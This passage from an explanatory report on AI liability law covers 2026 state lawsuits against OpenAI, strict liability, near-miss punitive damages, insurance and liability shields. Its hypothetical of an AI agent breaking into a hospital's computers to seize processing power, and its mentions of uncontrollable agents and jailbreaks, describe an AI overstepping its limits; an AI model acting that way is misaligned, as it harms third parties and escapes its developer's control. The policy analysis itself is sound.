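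Other states are suing too:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main complaint | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | 14 October | False safety claims, harm to children | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Public Citizen and others | 12 November | Unfair practices, public nuisance | No further frontier development by five companies |
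| California | 16 November | Unfair practices, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices |

Florida's request for a temporary order was still pending in mid-November. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states filed separate but coordinated suits with long identical passages. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Including Florida's, nine state courts could now answer many of the same questions differently, and OpenAI would in practice have to follow the strictest order unless it could vary its models by state.

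After Florida asked for the order in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, a much larger precaution than any court had required. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, so OpenAI might have paused without the lawsuit.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Liability is also cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident while regulators have to check every company. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims might never sue because they can't tell who harmed them or the harm appears years later.

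There are strong reasons to apply both liability and regulation to frontier AI. Developers understand their models far better than any agency does, which favors liability. But damages from the worst disasters would exceed developers' assets, and the victims might not be alive to sue, which favors regulation. The cost of checking every developer, usually a reason to prefer liability, matters less here because there are so few frontier developers. Shavell concluded that many risks call for both approaches, and these facts suggest using liability for ordinary harm and regulation for catastrophes.

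Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung reach a similar position on AI, treating tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, disagrees. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

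Weil also wants strict liability for frontier AI, which American law already imposes on people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. In the earlier example, the careful developer still leaves a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion attack, or $20 million of expected harm a year. If the model earns $15 million a year, its expected harm exceeds its earnings. Under negligence, the developer would keep running it, because victims would have no claim for an attack that happened despite its care. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to withdraw the model or find a safer one, and victims would not have to work out which precaution a secretive company should have taken.

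### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability still fails when nobody could pay for the disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters and proposes charging developers for them in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the harm the catastrophe would have caused.

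Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers to get more processing power and does $10 million of damage. The court finds that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. It also finds that releasing the agent had a 10% chance of causing a near miss like this one. Punitive damages of $1 billion would then make the developer's expected payment, 10% of $1 billion, equal to the expected loss.

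One objection is that companies would learn to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. Suppose a $5 million patch cut the chance of a hospital break-in from 10% to 1% but left the risk of disaster unchanged. The developer would save $90 million in expected punitive damages, and the public would lose the warning that a break-in provides. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award largely on whether the precautions that prevent the smaller harm also make the catastrophe less likely. The award would be much larger for a break-in that showed the developer could not control its agent than for one that a superficial patch could have prevented.

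The courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes that safety researchers help with the calculation. They could probably identify which failures resemble a catastrophe better than they could estimate its exact probability, so awards would remain uncertain even with their help.

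American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The hospital award would be 100 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that the law would have to change, and says most of his critics doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political feasibility rather than his reasoning.

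The proposal also depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which would bankrupt most developers and bring back the judgment-proof problem. And if the catastrophe came without warning, nobody would pay.

### Insurance

Insurance could provide more money to back a developer's promises, but insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. The newspaper had earlier reported that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for AI risks.

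Insurers worry particularly about many claims arriving at once. A fault in a popular model could injure customers of thousands of insured businesses on the same day, whereas one driver's mistake causes one crash. Exclusions can also put pressure on developers, because businesses that lose their cover may demand safer models or ask the developer to promise compensation.

Specialist insurers can ask AI developers for outside tests, access logs and a plan for withdrawing a faulty model, and charge more if a developer refuses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines its cover with audits against its own safety standard. Such terms give developers a financial reason to accept inspections that no law requires.

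Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses. Suppose the developer with $500 million in assets is strictly liable and must carry $2 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be about $60 million a year without the monitoring system and $20 million with it. The system would cost $20 million and save the developer $40 million in premiums, so the developer would install it despite its limited assets. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the monitoring is good.

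Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February. That would spare most small developers, but someone would first have to measure those capabilities, and would face the same difficulties as licensing evaluators. California and some other states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so the law might have to change before a policy could cover punitive damages for a near miss.

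No insurance policy could cover a $10 trillion disaster, because American property and liability insurers together hold only about $1 trillion in spare capital. Nuclear law is one example of how governments handle such risks. Plant operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which raises the total to about $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents, and safety depends more on inspectors than on insurers.

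### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Some legislators have proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if the developers meet a standard. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals using their AI, provided the developers published details of how it works. SB 813, a California bill also from 2025, would give developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Neither bill passed in 2025.

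Supporters of a liability shield argue that juries judge precautions with hindsight. A developer that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may hold back a useful model or waste money on defensive paperwork. A shield also rewards companies for accepting audits, which could be valuable where no law requires them.

If meeting a safety standard completely shields companies from liability, they have no reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer has met the standard by installing a $20 million monitoring system, and researchers then discover a new attack. A $5 million repair would prevent $15 million of expected harm. Ordinary negligence law would require the repair, but under a complete shield the developer would save $5 million by ignoring it. Shavell argued in 1984 that meeting a standard should not end a company's liability, because regulators never know enough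 to set the right standard for everyone.

His objection is especially strong for AI because standards become outdated so quickly. A safeguard that meets the standard in January may fail against a jailbreak published in March. Legislators could treat certification as rebuttable evidence of reasonable care, and withdraw this protection from a developer that knew about a serious weakness, such as the March jailbreak, and did not fix it.
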